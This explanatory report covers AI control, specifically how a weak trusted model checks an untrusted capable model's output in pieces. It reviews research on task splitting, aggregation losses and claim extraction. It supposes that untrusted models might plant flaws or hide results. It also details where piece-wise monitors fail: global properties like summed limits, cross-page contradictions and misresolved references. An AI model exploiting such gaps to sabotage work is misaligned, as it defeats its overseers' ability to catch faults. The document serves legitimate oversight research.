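# Checking an untrusted model's output in small pieces

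## What does it mean to check a model's output in small pieces?

Checking in small pieces is a way of supervising a capable AI model with a weaker one. The capable model produces something long, such as a program, a research report or a month's payments. Someone cuts it into short parts. The weaker model judges each part while seeing little or nothing of the others, and a last step combines the verdicts into one decision about the whole.

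The method exists because a capable model is not always a trustworthy one. A company may have a model that is strong enough to do the work but that nobody can vouch for. It might put a flaw into a program on purpose, or leave an awkward result out of a report. The same company may have an older, smaller model that it has fair reason to believe is honest. The small model could check the large one's work, but a model too weak to write a program is probably also too weak to read all of it and tell whether it is safe.

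This difficulty arose for human checkers before it arose for weak models. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used the phrase "beyond human scale" for work such as running the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot take in enough information to judge a machine's performance. The research group Ought compared the problem to hiring experts in *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of a 2019 talk. In its example, a client puts a hard question to experts who may care only about their pay. The client may have to wait years to see how their advice turns out, and cannot follow their full reasoning because they know more than the client does.

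### Terms and measures

An *untrusted model* is a capable model whose output must be checked because it might be deliberately harmful. Such a model may in fact behave well, but its operators can't be sure that it will. A *trusted monitor* is a weaker model that judges this output and that its operators believe is not deceptive. It can still make frequent mistakes because it lacks ability.

A *piece* is whatever the monitor judges at one time, such as a function in a program, a paragraph, or one step of an argument. The monitor may also receive *shared context*, which is information about the whole output, like the instructions for the task. The *aggregator* is the rule, model or person that turns the verdicts on the pieces into a verdict on the whole.

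Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it flags 10 of 200 harmless reports, the rate is 5%. A low rate is not enough to make a monitor useful, since one that never flags anything has a rate of zero. Most monitors score each item for suspicion, and the operators choose the score that triggers an alarm. *AUROC* (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one. Suppose two bad reports score 9 and 5, and four good ones score 7, 3, 2 and 1. The bad report scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a bad and a good report, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a monitor that scores every bad item above every good one has an AUROC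 of 1.

Either number can be measured over pieces or over whole outputs, and the two results can differ. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless paragraphs may wrongly flag a far larger share of harmless reports, depending on how the aggregator treats a single flagged paragraph.

### Cutting the output and cutting the task

In *output splitting*, the untrusted model does the whole job in its own way, and someone then cuts the finished output into pieces for checking. In *task splitting*, someone divides the job before the work starts, so that each part is done and checked separately.

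*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses output splitting to oversee AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example to book flights or edit files. It starts from the finished record of what an agent did. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, each of which needs only a fraction of the record. Ordinary code finds the answers that are in plain data fields, such as prices, and the language model answers the rest. The aggregator is logic software called Z3, which assumes the answers are correct and checks whether they satisfy every condition the user set.

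The paper's toy example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and the condition that, if the traveller flies, the hotel booking must not begin before the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel booking begins a day too early, and that one failure is enough for the solver to reject the trip. The example divides the checking by question rather than by section of text. The question about cost draws on both bookings, so a checker who saw only the hotel receipt could not answer it.

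Z3 will not make logical errors, but it cannot detect that an answer it received was false or that the conditions miss part of what the user wanted. The check therefore depends on the small questions and on whoever chose them. Zhou and colleagues report that a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size) detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters with over 90% accuracy. This is close to the arrangement of weak monitor and strong model described above, but the judge and agents all belonged to the Qwen-2.5 family, which dates from 2024. The reference verdicts also came from a majority vote among three much stronger models, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with those models rather than with an independently known truth.

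In task splitting, the person or program that plans the job divides it into parts. The untrusted model, or several separate copies of it, then carries out one part at a time, and the trusted monitor judges each part as it comes in. The aggregator combines the verdicts, as it does after output splitting, but somebody also has to assemble the parts, which may introduce new faults. Output splitting doesn't need this step because the work is already in one piece.

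Early trials of task splitting were about competence, not trust. EleutherAI, an open research collective, tried it on short nested sums with GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On the easiest sums, the model was right about 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% of the time when it worked step by step. With three levels of nesting, the stepwise figure fell to 17%, because one wrong step spoils everything after it. A worker that errs on 1% of steps will, on average, make its first error after about a hundred steps.

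*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs one at a time, into the smallest possible subtasks. The system made several attempts at each subtask and chose an answer by vote, with a filter meant to reduce errors that the attempts might share. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

Voting of this kind protects against accidental errors but much less against deliberate harm, because copies of one untrusted model could all cast the same bad vote. When harm may be deliberate, something other than that model has to judge each part, and in this scheme the trusted monitor does so.

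### Factored cognition

In AI research, the idea of giving small parts to workers who cannot see the whole goes back to Paul Christiano and to Ought, which he supported as a board member. They called it factored cognition. Ought (2018) described the project as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking among "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

A thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the appeal of dividing work into small pieces. A person with 15 minutes at a computer could get much more done if, during that time, they could hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of their own. If each copy can also call on 100 more, the second layer has up to 10,000 copies, and no one in the tree has thought for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree could and could not solve.

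Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned the tree into a method for training a model, called Iterated Amplification. A person splits a question too large to answer alone into useful subquestions. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. The person doesn't need to see all the material. If asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, they can split the question without reading the document, and keep splitting until each subquestion depends on one isolated fact.

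That was the hope, but the paper tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm split up the problems in place of a person. The paper says these experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real work. It adds that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be far less efficient than considering it whole. Ought admitted in the summer of 2018 that it had run only informal trials with single users.

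In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, which is close to the subject of this report. In factored generation, the participants in its experiments split up a task in order to do it. In factored evaluation, they split up the checking of answers that somebody else had already produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates generation with the task of listing all the nouns in a sentence, and evaluation with the task of deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that same question. The group had practical reasons for the switch. Capable experts already exist, so rebuilding their abilities out of tiny steps is wasteful. Checking is also often easier than doing, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one.

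The 2019 talk works through a harder case. A client is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says yes, another says no, and the client cannot tell who is right. But the client can ask the experts what factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts mention, then read the posts to see which expert reported them faithfully. These answers help to settle the larger question of which factors matter at all, which helps to settle the next question, and so on up to the decision about surgery.

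Ought's experiments with factored evaluation included an adversary. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, which was less than the full review. An honest expert and a malicious one, who had both read the full review, gave competing answers, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. Whenever the experts disagreed about a subquestion, a new judge had to resolve that dispute under the same reading limit. Neither expert could fake a quotation. The malicious expert was the direct forerunner of the untrusted model, and the judge was the direct forerunner of the trusted monitor. After some months, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for over two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching an answer.

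In an experiment by Ought (2020), experts read film reviews, made a claim about each that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations meant to undermine the claim. Each judge saw a single step of a tree, and a "weakest-link" rule rejected the whole claim if any step looked invalid. Without any evidence, the judges did no better than chance. With the deepest trees, the procedure rejected 24 of 25 false claims but also 14 of 24 true ones, which is a false alarm rate of 58% in the terms above. (Ought uses "false positive" for the reverse, a false claim that was accepted.) The researchers tuned the settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results, so the experiment shows little more than that judges with a narrow view can pick up some real signal.

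Even after those experiments, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count breaking a task into parts that are easier to supervise among the leading ideas for overseeing research done by AI. They doubt that existing schemes are enough because of the aggregator. Each finding in a body of research may be correct on its own, but the aggregator may still combine them into a badly wrong conclusion, for example by treating findings that share an assumption as independent.

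### Forty purchase orders

A simpler case has the same structure. A company lets an untrusted model prepare its purchase orders. No order may exceed $500, and the orders together may not exceed $10,000. The model prepares 40 orders of $400 each. The trusted monitor sees one order at a time, with the two rules as shared context, and the aggregator approves the batch if every order passes.

The $500 limit on each order is a *local property*, which the monitor can check by judging each piece alone. The $10,000 limit on the sum is a *global property*, which depends on how the pieces relate or add up, so the monitor can't check it by looking at any single order. The monitor compares each of the forty $400 orders with the $500 limit and correctly passes them all. The aggregator also follows its rule, and the company approves $16,000 of spending. Any 25 of the orders would have been within both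 limits, so nobody can point to a particular order that the monitor should have stopped.

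## Why would a weak model judge a short piece better than a long whole?

In the purchase-order example, the monitor judged all forty orders correctly, but the company still overspent. A monitor that received all forty in one prompt could have added them up. Splitting removes that chance, so it needs another advantage. Its supporters expect a weak model to make fewer mistakes on a short piece than on a long whole.

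Splitting the input into small pieces makes a weak model's task easier in two ways. Each piece is shorter, so the model has fewer irrelevant lines to search through to find the few that matter. Each prompt also contains fewer tasks. A request to check forty orders is forty tasks, even if it fits on a page. Length and the number of tasks usually grow together, so it takes a careful experiment to tell which one caused the model's errors.

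### Both burdens in one small model

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately on Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers wanted to save money by having a small model on a laptop read long documents instead of GPT-4o, a large model priced by the amount of text. They first needed to know where the small model failed.

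To test the effect of length, the researchers took 512-token chunks from financial documents (a token is a word or part of one) and had GPT-4o write simple extraction questions about them. The small model answered 59% correctly when it saw a single chunk. When that chunk was mixed in with others, accuracy fell to 54% with 16 chunks, 50% with 32, 48% with 64 and 46% with 128 (about 65,000 tokens). The "13%" fall in the paper's summary is therefore in percentage points. That is a fairly mild drop for a text 128 times as long, and more than two thirds of it had occurred by 32 chunks.

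Increasing the number of instructions in the prompt did far more harm. The model was right 70% of the time with one instruction, 40% with two, 20% with three and 15% with four. Narayan and colleagues describe the difference between one and four instructions as a 56-point gain from sending the parts as separate requests.

Part of this gain may be plain arithmetic. If a reply counts as correct only when every part is correct, then four independent answers that are each right 70% of the time will all be right only 24% of the time, even if they are requested separately. On that reading, asking for all four together accounts for the drop from 24% to 15%, and the drop from 70% to 24% comes from needing four right answers. Separate requests make each answer better, but the drop from 70% to 24% remains for anyone who needs all four.

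The full system, MinionS, addresses both problems. GPT-4o never sees the document. It writes a short program that cuts the document into chunks and attaches a one-step instruction to each. The small model carries out these jobs in parallel and abstains if a chunk holds nothing relevant. GPT-4o then reads the remaining replies and either answers or starts another round. The tests used questions about financial reports, patient records and scientific papers, with average inputs of 54,000 to 143,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 72.4% when it read the full input and worked alone.

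| Who does the work | Llama 8B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, whole document | 44.4% | 21.3% |
| Small model reads the whole document and chats with GPT-4o | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| Small model reads pieces; GPT-4o plans and combines | 70.9% | 66.2% |

With the 8B model the system kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy, and with the 3B Llama 91.4%. (The paper's own summary gives 93.4% for 3B models. That number fits its Qwen2.5 results, and the appendix lists one of the three scores behind it under a 7B model.)

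The middle row is the most useful baseline for judging what the pieces contribute, because GPT-4o helps there too. From the middle row to the bottom row, the 8B model gains 8 points and the 3B model gains 14. Most of the 3B model's improvement from 21% came from adding GPT-4o.

In *Minions*, a strong model divides the work and combines the results. In oversight, the strong model is the one under suspicion, so something weaker has to do both. The task in *Minions* was also to find facts stated in the documents, which is easier than deciding whether a piece of code is malicious. *Minions* is good evidence that small models can handle pieces of documents they cannot handle whole, but not that a small model could run the entire scheme.

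### Three places where a split system loses

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, worked out a way to say where a split system goes wrong. It compares four scores on the same task:

- S₀, the score of a perfect answer;
- S₁, the score if every piece gets a perfect report and the best possible aggregator combines the reports;
- S₂, the score with perfect reports and the real aggregator;
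- S₃, the score with the real reports and the real aggregator.

Each step down the list is a ratio. S₁/S₀ is what survives the cutting itself, S₂/S₁ is what survives the real aggregator, and S₃/S₂ is what survives the real model's errors on pieces. Multiply the three and the middle scores cancel, which leaves S₃/S₀, the share of a perfect score that the system keeps. Xu and colleagues then define a loss as minus the natural logarithm of a ratio. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

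total loss = task loss + aggregation loss + model loss.

Suppose a company has 100 batches of purchase orders and the score is the share of batches judged correctly. A perfect judge gets all 100 right. Perfect pass-or-fail verdicts on single orders, combined in the best possible way, get 90 right, because the other ten batches broke only the limit on the sum of their orders. The company's real aggregator would get 72 right from the same perfect verdicts, and it gets 54 right from the real monitor's verdicts. Replacing the monitor with a flawless one would therefore raise the score only from 0.54 to 0.72. The ratios between successive scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Taking minus the natural logarithm of each gives a loss of 0.105 for the task, 0.223 for the aggregator and 0.288 for the model, which add up to 0.616, or minus the logarithm of 0.54.

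Task loss depends on what a report is allowed to contain. If the monitor had returned the amount of each order along with its verdict, an aggregator could have added the amounts, and this loss would be zero. Xu and colleagues give a similar case. Finding the second-smallest number in a long list requires the two smallest numbers from every piece, not just the second-smallest, since the two smallest in the whole list could be in the same piece.

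The sum of losses follows from the definitions, so it can't be false. It is also hard to measure, because normally nobody has the perfect reports or the best possible aggregator. As a stand-in, Xu and colleagues varied the length of the pieces and observed how the scores changed. Their proposition about what happens as inputs get longer is the part of the theory that could be wrong.

### When pieces should win

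The proposition is that weak models working on pieces eventually beat one strong model working on the whole as the input gets longer. It assumes that the strong model's loss per unit of length rises without limit. It also assumes that the split system uses pieces of fixed size, and that each piece adds at most a fixed amount of loss, overhead included. The split system's loss therefore grows at most in proportion to length, so beyond some length it must be smaller than the strong model's.

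The proposition implies that the split system will outperform the strong model at some length, but neither system may be useful at that length. As an example with invented numbers, let T be the length in thousands of tokens, and let the loss be 0.0001 × T² for the strong model and 0.01 × T for the split system. At 50,000 tokens, the strong model keeps 78% of a perfect score and the split system keeps 61%. At 100,000, both keep 37%. At 200,000, the split system keeps 14% and the strong model keeps 2%.

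The claim about the strong model can be checked by converting the accuracy scores in the same paper into losses. On a task that required looking up the value stored under a key in a long list of pairs, GPT-4o scored 1.00 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, so its loss was zero throughout. On another task, which required finding, say, the third-largest number in a list, its accuracy fell from 0.54 at 64,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000. Its loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11, a factor of 1.8 for a doubling of length, which is slightly less than proportional. However, GPT-4o already got a third of the lists wrong at 1,000 tokens, and the loss added beyond that level grew 3.3-fold over the last doubling. Weaker models fit the assumption better. The clearest support comes from Llama 70B, whose accuracy on the key-value task dropped from 0.91 to 0.15 over the same doubling, a twentyfold rise in loss.

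Newer data support the same conclusion. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a roughly constant number of points each time the length doubled, which is a slower decline than the proposition needs. Past 128,000 tokens the models diverged, and some models' scores dropped sharply.

Monitors raise a further difficulty because the loss on a verdict is limited. If half the programs are safe and half are unsafe, a monitor that can't follow a program at all can still guess, which is right half the time and gives a loss of 0.69. Unless length makes the monitor worse than guessing, its loss won't rise above 0.69, and once it reaches that level, its loss per token shrinks as the input grows. Strictly speaking, the proposition doesn't cover yes-or-no verdicts.

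The assumption about the pieces looks safer on the monitor's side, since a piece of fixed size doesn't get harder to read as the whole gets longer. But the aggregator receives more reports as the output grows. Xu and colleagues assume either that its errors grow at most in proportion to the number of reports, or that aggregators work in layers. This is doubtful if the aggregator is itself a language model. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on classifying and totaling up to 2,000 easy items, and every model failed more than 80% of the time at the top of that range. Links between pieces are also a problem, because they can multiply faster than the pieces do. Going from 40 orders to 80, for example, raises the number of pairs from 780 to 3,160.

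### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

The proposition claims more than oversight needs. Because the strong model is not available as a judge, the weak model reading pieces only has to beat the same weak model reading the whole, and Xu and colleagues report scores for that comparison. In the table below, the columns for pieces give the best result over piece lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The best length was chosen with hindsight, so these columns somewhat overstate how well splitting works.

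| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, pieces | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions on a long text | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions on a long text | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
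| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Most rows show accuracy, but the rows for open questions and summaries show overlap with a reference text, so numbers in different rows are not comparable.

Splitting helped most when the answer was in one place or when simple partial answers were easy to combine. On the number task, both weaker models scored higher with pieces (0.55 and 0.57) than GPT-4o did with the whole list (0.33), which is consistent with the proposition. With summaries, GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing from splitting.

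In character inference, by contrast, longer pieces gave better results. The models read a script with one character's name hidden and had to work out who it was from how the people dealt with each other. Llama 70B named the right character 4% of the time with pieces of 1,000 tokens, 7% with 16,000, 17% with 64,000 and 18% with the whole script. The clues lie in exchanges scattered over many scenes, and a reader of one scene can't tell which of its details will matter. The task was hard even with the whole script, but the results show task loss outweighing model loss on a realistic text. For some properties, one can prove that no check of single pieces will find them.

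### What length costs newer models

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the strongest models have since become much better at ignoring padding. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded the prompts of abstract puzzles with unrelated problems. GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens and 42.0% at about 790,000, a difference within the noise of ten runs. (What the first 99,000 tokens cost, the comparison doesn't show.)

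Most models do worse on longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points, though one model lost nothing. Many of the others invented answers more often at the longer length when asked about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B did so 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000. A monitor that did this would report faults that don't exist. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their prompt, also found that every model did worse as inputs got longer, with either brief or extended reasoning. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that open Qwen models drop suddenly past a certain length, from about 0.55 to 0.3 on a score that combines precision and completeness. However, it compared inputs at their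 natural lengths, so the long ones may also have been harder.

The effect of extra length depends heavily on what the added text contains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025. Each prompt contained one fact the model had to recall, such as a secret code for the word "river". Liu padded the prompt either with neutral text or with more statements of the same form, some of which gave "river" a different code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, neutral text barely lowered accuracy, which stayed at 0.96 or above up to 32,000 tokens. Statements of the same form, at the same positions, lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.21.

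The reason probably lies in how such a model spreads its attention. It gives every token in the prompt a score, and the weight on the evidence is

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + the sum of eˢ′ over all other tokens),

where s is the score of the evidence and s′ the score of another token. Suppose the evidence scores 5 and a thousand neutral tokens score −3 each. The evidence keeps 75% of the weight. Add just three near-copies that score 4.5 and its weight falls to 32%. In Liu's measurements the weight on the evidence accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in loss between trials, and the logarithm of length for 2 to 8%. Liu didn't intervene on the weights, so this is a strong correlation and not yet a proven cause.

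Liu's result may help explain why Llama-3.2-3B, at around 65,000 tokens, answered 46% of the questions about financial documents in one 2025 paper but scored only 1% on the key-value task in the other. A list of key-value pairs consists entirely of lookalikes, while most of a financial report is unrelated to the question. The comparison is inexact, because the harmful lookalikes in Liu's tests were the ones that contradicted the fact, and Liu could isolate their effect only in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens.

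Splitting output into short pieces both helps and hinders a monitor. A long program contains many similar functions, and a short piece leaves out most of the code that could be confused with the line that matters. But if an untrusted model gives one figure on page 3 and a different one on page 40, the fault is the contradiction between them, which a monitor that sees one page at a time can't detect.

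Splitting also lets the overseer choose a monitor with a shorter input limit, since it only has to read short pieces. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared versions of the same Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models with different input limits, and the long-input versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. Model size is also a poor guide to choosing a monitor. *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) found that the small Phi-3-mini beat some models of about 8 billion parameters on lookups in inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

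Reducing context can also hurt performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) followed AI agents through chains of up to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the chain multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Compressing the context worsened that factor to about 0.50, while padding the context made no significant difference to the rate of decline. The agents needed their history because each step built on earlier ones. A monitor that judges step 30 without seeing steps 1 to 29 may also lack information it needs.

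### What many jobs cost newer models

The number of items a model must handle has held up better than length as a reason to split up the work. Chen and colleagues used only items that all 16 of their models had classified correctly one at a time. They then gave the models between 2 and 2,000 items at once, with tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a set of film reviews. Success rates fell slowly at first, noticeably past 200 items, and almost to zero past 1,000. To test whether length was the cause, the researchers added junk text to every item, which more than doubled the length of the prompts but hardly changed success rates. Across all their trials, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length, and the correlation with length almost disappeared when the number of items was held fixed.

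The test was strict, since a count that is off by one is wrong. Even a model that errs on one item in a thousand would get a count of a thousand items right only about 37% of the time. But the models had already got these items right one by one, so calling the model separately on each item and adding up the results with an ordinary program should have done far better. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They did find that the model left out some of the items in 171 trials, nearly all with 500 items or more, and suggested working in batches in only 27 of them, which should worry anyone who gives a monitor a long list.

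Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, offer an explanation for models that reason step by step before they answer. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and counted the reasoning tokens spent on each. Tokens per problem fell roughly as a power of the number of problems, with a typical exponent of −0.54. With six problems, each gets about 38% of the reasoning it would get alone, although there is plenty of room for more. The model still solves easy problems because it was overthinking them anyway, but it fails on problems that need long reasoning because they now get too little. A subtle, deliberately planted flaw is likely to need long reasoning to find.

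Padding can have the same effect. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by half. In a follow-up on olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy dropped mostly on medium and hard problems. So even a model that finds the relevant part of a long input may reason less about it.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. With six graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 10.3 points for Qwen3 4B, 4.0 for Qwen3.8 27B and 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3 4B lost less on easier material, dropping 1.8 points on general knowledge and 1.1 on school and competition mathematics. Opus 5 still lost about 7 points when a prompt contained ten questions, each of which it had solved in all three attempts when given that question alone.

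The advantage of pieces has therefore shrunk most for the strongest models, so a weak model working on pieces is now less likely to beat a strong one working on the whole. The result on the number task depended on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, losing half its accuracy by 128,000 tokens. A model whose accuracy barely drops with several hundred thousand tokens of padding would be much harder to beat. Small models still lose a good deal of accuracy when a prompt contains rival statements, long lists or several hard questions, though most of the small models measured were released in 2024 and 2025. A trusted monitor is usually a small or old model, so it can still benefit from short pieces. That benefit will probably shrink each time its operators come to trust a newer model.

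## How should an output be cut, and what should each checker be told?

A short piece helps a weak monitor only if it contains the information needed to reach a verdict. Someone has to decide where each piece begins and ends, and what to tell the monitor about the rest of the output. The two decisions are linked because shared context can restore information that a cut removes from a piece, though it makes the prompt longer.

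### Units of cutting

| Unit | What it keeps together | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length window | Neighbouring text on any subject | The two halves of anything that crosses a boundary |
| Overlapping windows | The same, plus any passage no longer than the overlap | Related passages that lie far apart |
| Sentence | A statement and its qualifications | Words like "he" and "it" from the names they stand for |
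| Single claim | One checkable fact | The fact from its date, place or exceptions |
| Reasoning step | One inference | The inference from the earlier results it uses |
| Code function | The lines that carry out one operation | The operation from the code that calls it |
| Agent action | A command and its settings | The command from the user's request and from earlier commands |

Fixed-length windows work on any text because the cutter only has to count tokens. They split any passage that crosses a boundary, but this is fairly rare for short passages. Windows of L tokens split a randomly placed passage of m tokens with a probability of about m/L. For a 200-token function, that is 5% with windows of 4,000 tokens and a little over 1% with windows of 16,000.

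An overlap repeats the end of each window at the start of the next. With an overlap of 1,000 tokens, any passage of up to 1,000 tokens appears whole in at least one window. Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama 70B on inputs of 128,000 tokens, in eight comparisons covering four tasks and two window sizes. The overlap raised the score by 0.01 in two comparisons, made no difference in three and lowered it in three. The largest change was a fall from 0.63 to 0.54 on open questions about a long text. Boundaries split few short passages, so the overlap had little to fix, and it can't bring together clues that are many pages apart. The aggregator may also receive duplicate or conflicting reports. These results are averages for one model. An overlap could still be worth the extra reading for the operators of a monitor, who may care more about catching one flaw that a boundary would split than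 about a small change in the average.

Another solution is to cut where the text already has a break. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes a fact-checking system whose cutter looks first for breaks between paragraphs, then lines, then sentences. Programs can similarly be cut into functions.

Reasoning steps and agent actions also have clear boundaries, but they depend heavily on what came before. A checker can't judge the step "so x = 4" without the equation behind it, so a sensible piece contains the step and the earlier results it uses. Similarly, a monitor needs to see at least the user's request to tell whether a command to delete a folder is what the user asked for or sabotage.

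### Choosing a size by trial

No formula gives the right piece size, because the trade-off between the monitor's errors and the links broken by cutting varies by task and model. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that operators list some candidate sizes, run the whole system on a few random documents at each size, and keep the size with the best average score.

To see how well this works, they also found the best sizes the slow way, by running every document at every size. These were the best piece lengths, in tokens, for inputs of 128,000 tokens:

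| Task | GPT-4o mini | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions on a long text | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 or 16,000 |
| Summarise a book | 4,000 or 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The best piece size varied eightfold across two tasks and three models from 2024, so a size tuned for one monitor may work poorly for another. On the open questions, Llama 70B's score fell from 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens to 0.44 with pieces of 1,000.

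Xu and colleagues conclude that three to five documents per size are enough to get close to the best score, but their results are stronger evidence for five than for three. With three documents, the chosen size matched the best score in only one of the six cases, and for Qwen 72B on summaries it scored 0.23 when 0.29 was possible. The chosen size matched the best score in four cases with five documents and in five cases with ten.

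A monitor probably needs more samples than that. Answers and summaries receive graded scores, while a monitor's verdict is either right or wrong, which makes small samples noisier. A monitor that is right 70% of the time will get between five and nine of ten outputs right in about 92% of trials, so ten outputs aren't enough to tell it from one that is right 80% of the time. The sample must also include outputs with known flaws, because a trial on only harmless outputs measures only false alarms. Using the same outputs at every size would help too. Xu and colleagues drew new random documents for each size, so some of the differences between sizes may have been differences between documents.

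### Checking one claim at a time

Fact-checkers have worked out the use of very small pieces in more detail than most. Their usual method has five steps:

1. Extract the separate factual claims from the text.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Search a trusted source for evidence about it.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

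*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is the precedent for this method and has every step except the second. It asked language models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. It used units smaller than a sentence because the version of ChatGPT at the time put an average of 4.4 facts into a sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Wikipedia supported 58% of all the facts in ChatGPT's biographies.

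To see why the second step matters, suppose an untrusted model writes this about a supplier: "Anna Berg founded Norvik Pumps in 2009. Her brother Lars became its director in 2018. He had previously run Halden Valves. It paid a fine in 2016 for false safety certificates." The first three sentences are true. The last is false, because Norvik Pumps paid that fine, not Halden Valves. Each sentence contains one claim, and the monitor, which has access to company records, judges them one at a time.

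| Claim as extracted | Verdict | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg founded Norvik Pumps in 2009. | Supported | No change | Supported |
| Her brother Lars became its director in 2018. | Not supported | Anna Berg's brother Lars became director of Norvik Pumps in 2018. | Supported |
| He had previously run Halden Valves. | Supported | Anna Berg's brother Lars ran Halden Valves before 2018. | Supported |
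| It paid a fine in 2016 for false safety certificates. | Supported | Halden Valves paid a fine in 2016 for false safety certificates. | Not supported |

For the second claim, the monitor can't identify whose brother Lars is or which company he directed, so it finds no evidence and raises a false alarm. The third verdict is right by luck, since any man who had run Halden Valves would have fit the claim. The fourth verdict is dangerous because the monitor finds the record of Norvik's fine, resolves "it" to Norvik, and passes the only false statement in the paragraph.

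Both sets of verdicts give a score of 3/4, so an average can look right while the verdicts behind it are wrong. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic checker, but that figure is the gap between its average score and the score from human checkers, which means errors in opposite directions cancel out. The score also gives every claim equal weight, although a company choosing a supplier would care far more about the fine than about the year of founding.

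*FactBench* (2024) points out that Min and colleagues' method received the relevant Wikipedia pages along with the biography. On a page about one person, "he" nearly always means that person, so they could manage without the second step. SAFE, a later system, searches the whole web with Google instead. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), it must resolve every vague reference, and does so by prompting a language model once for each claim.

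Claimify, a successor from Microsoft Research described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), allows for unclear references that may be impossible to resolve. Ordinary software first splits an answer into sentences. A language model then reads each sentence with the user's question and some neighbouring sentences, and removes anything unverifiable. Next, the model looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "it". If readers would probably agree on the meaning, the model writes that meaning in. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. Finally, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets, so that a checker can see what was added. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026)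 similarly permit the answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

A fact-checker can prudently set an unclear sentence aside, but an overseer who does so leaves part of the output unchecked. The aggregator should therefore treat an unclear sentence as a warning and send it to someone who can see more of the text.

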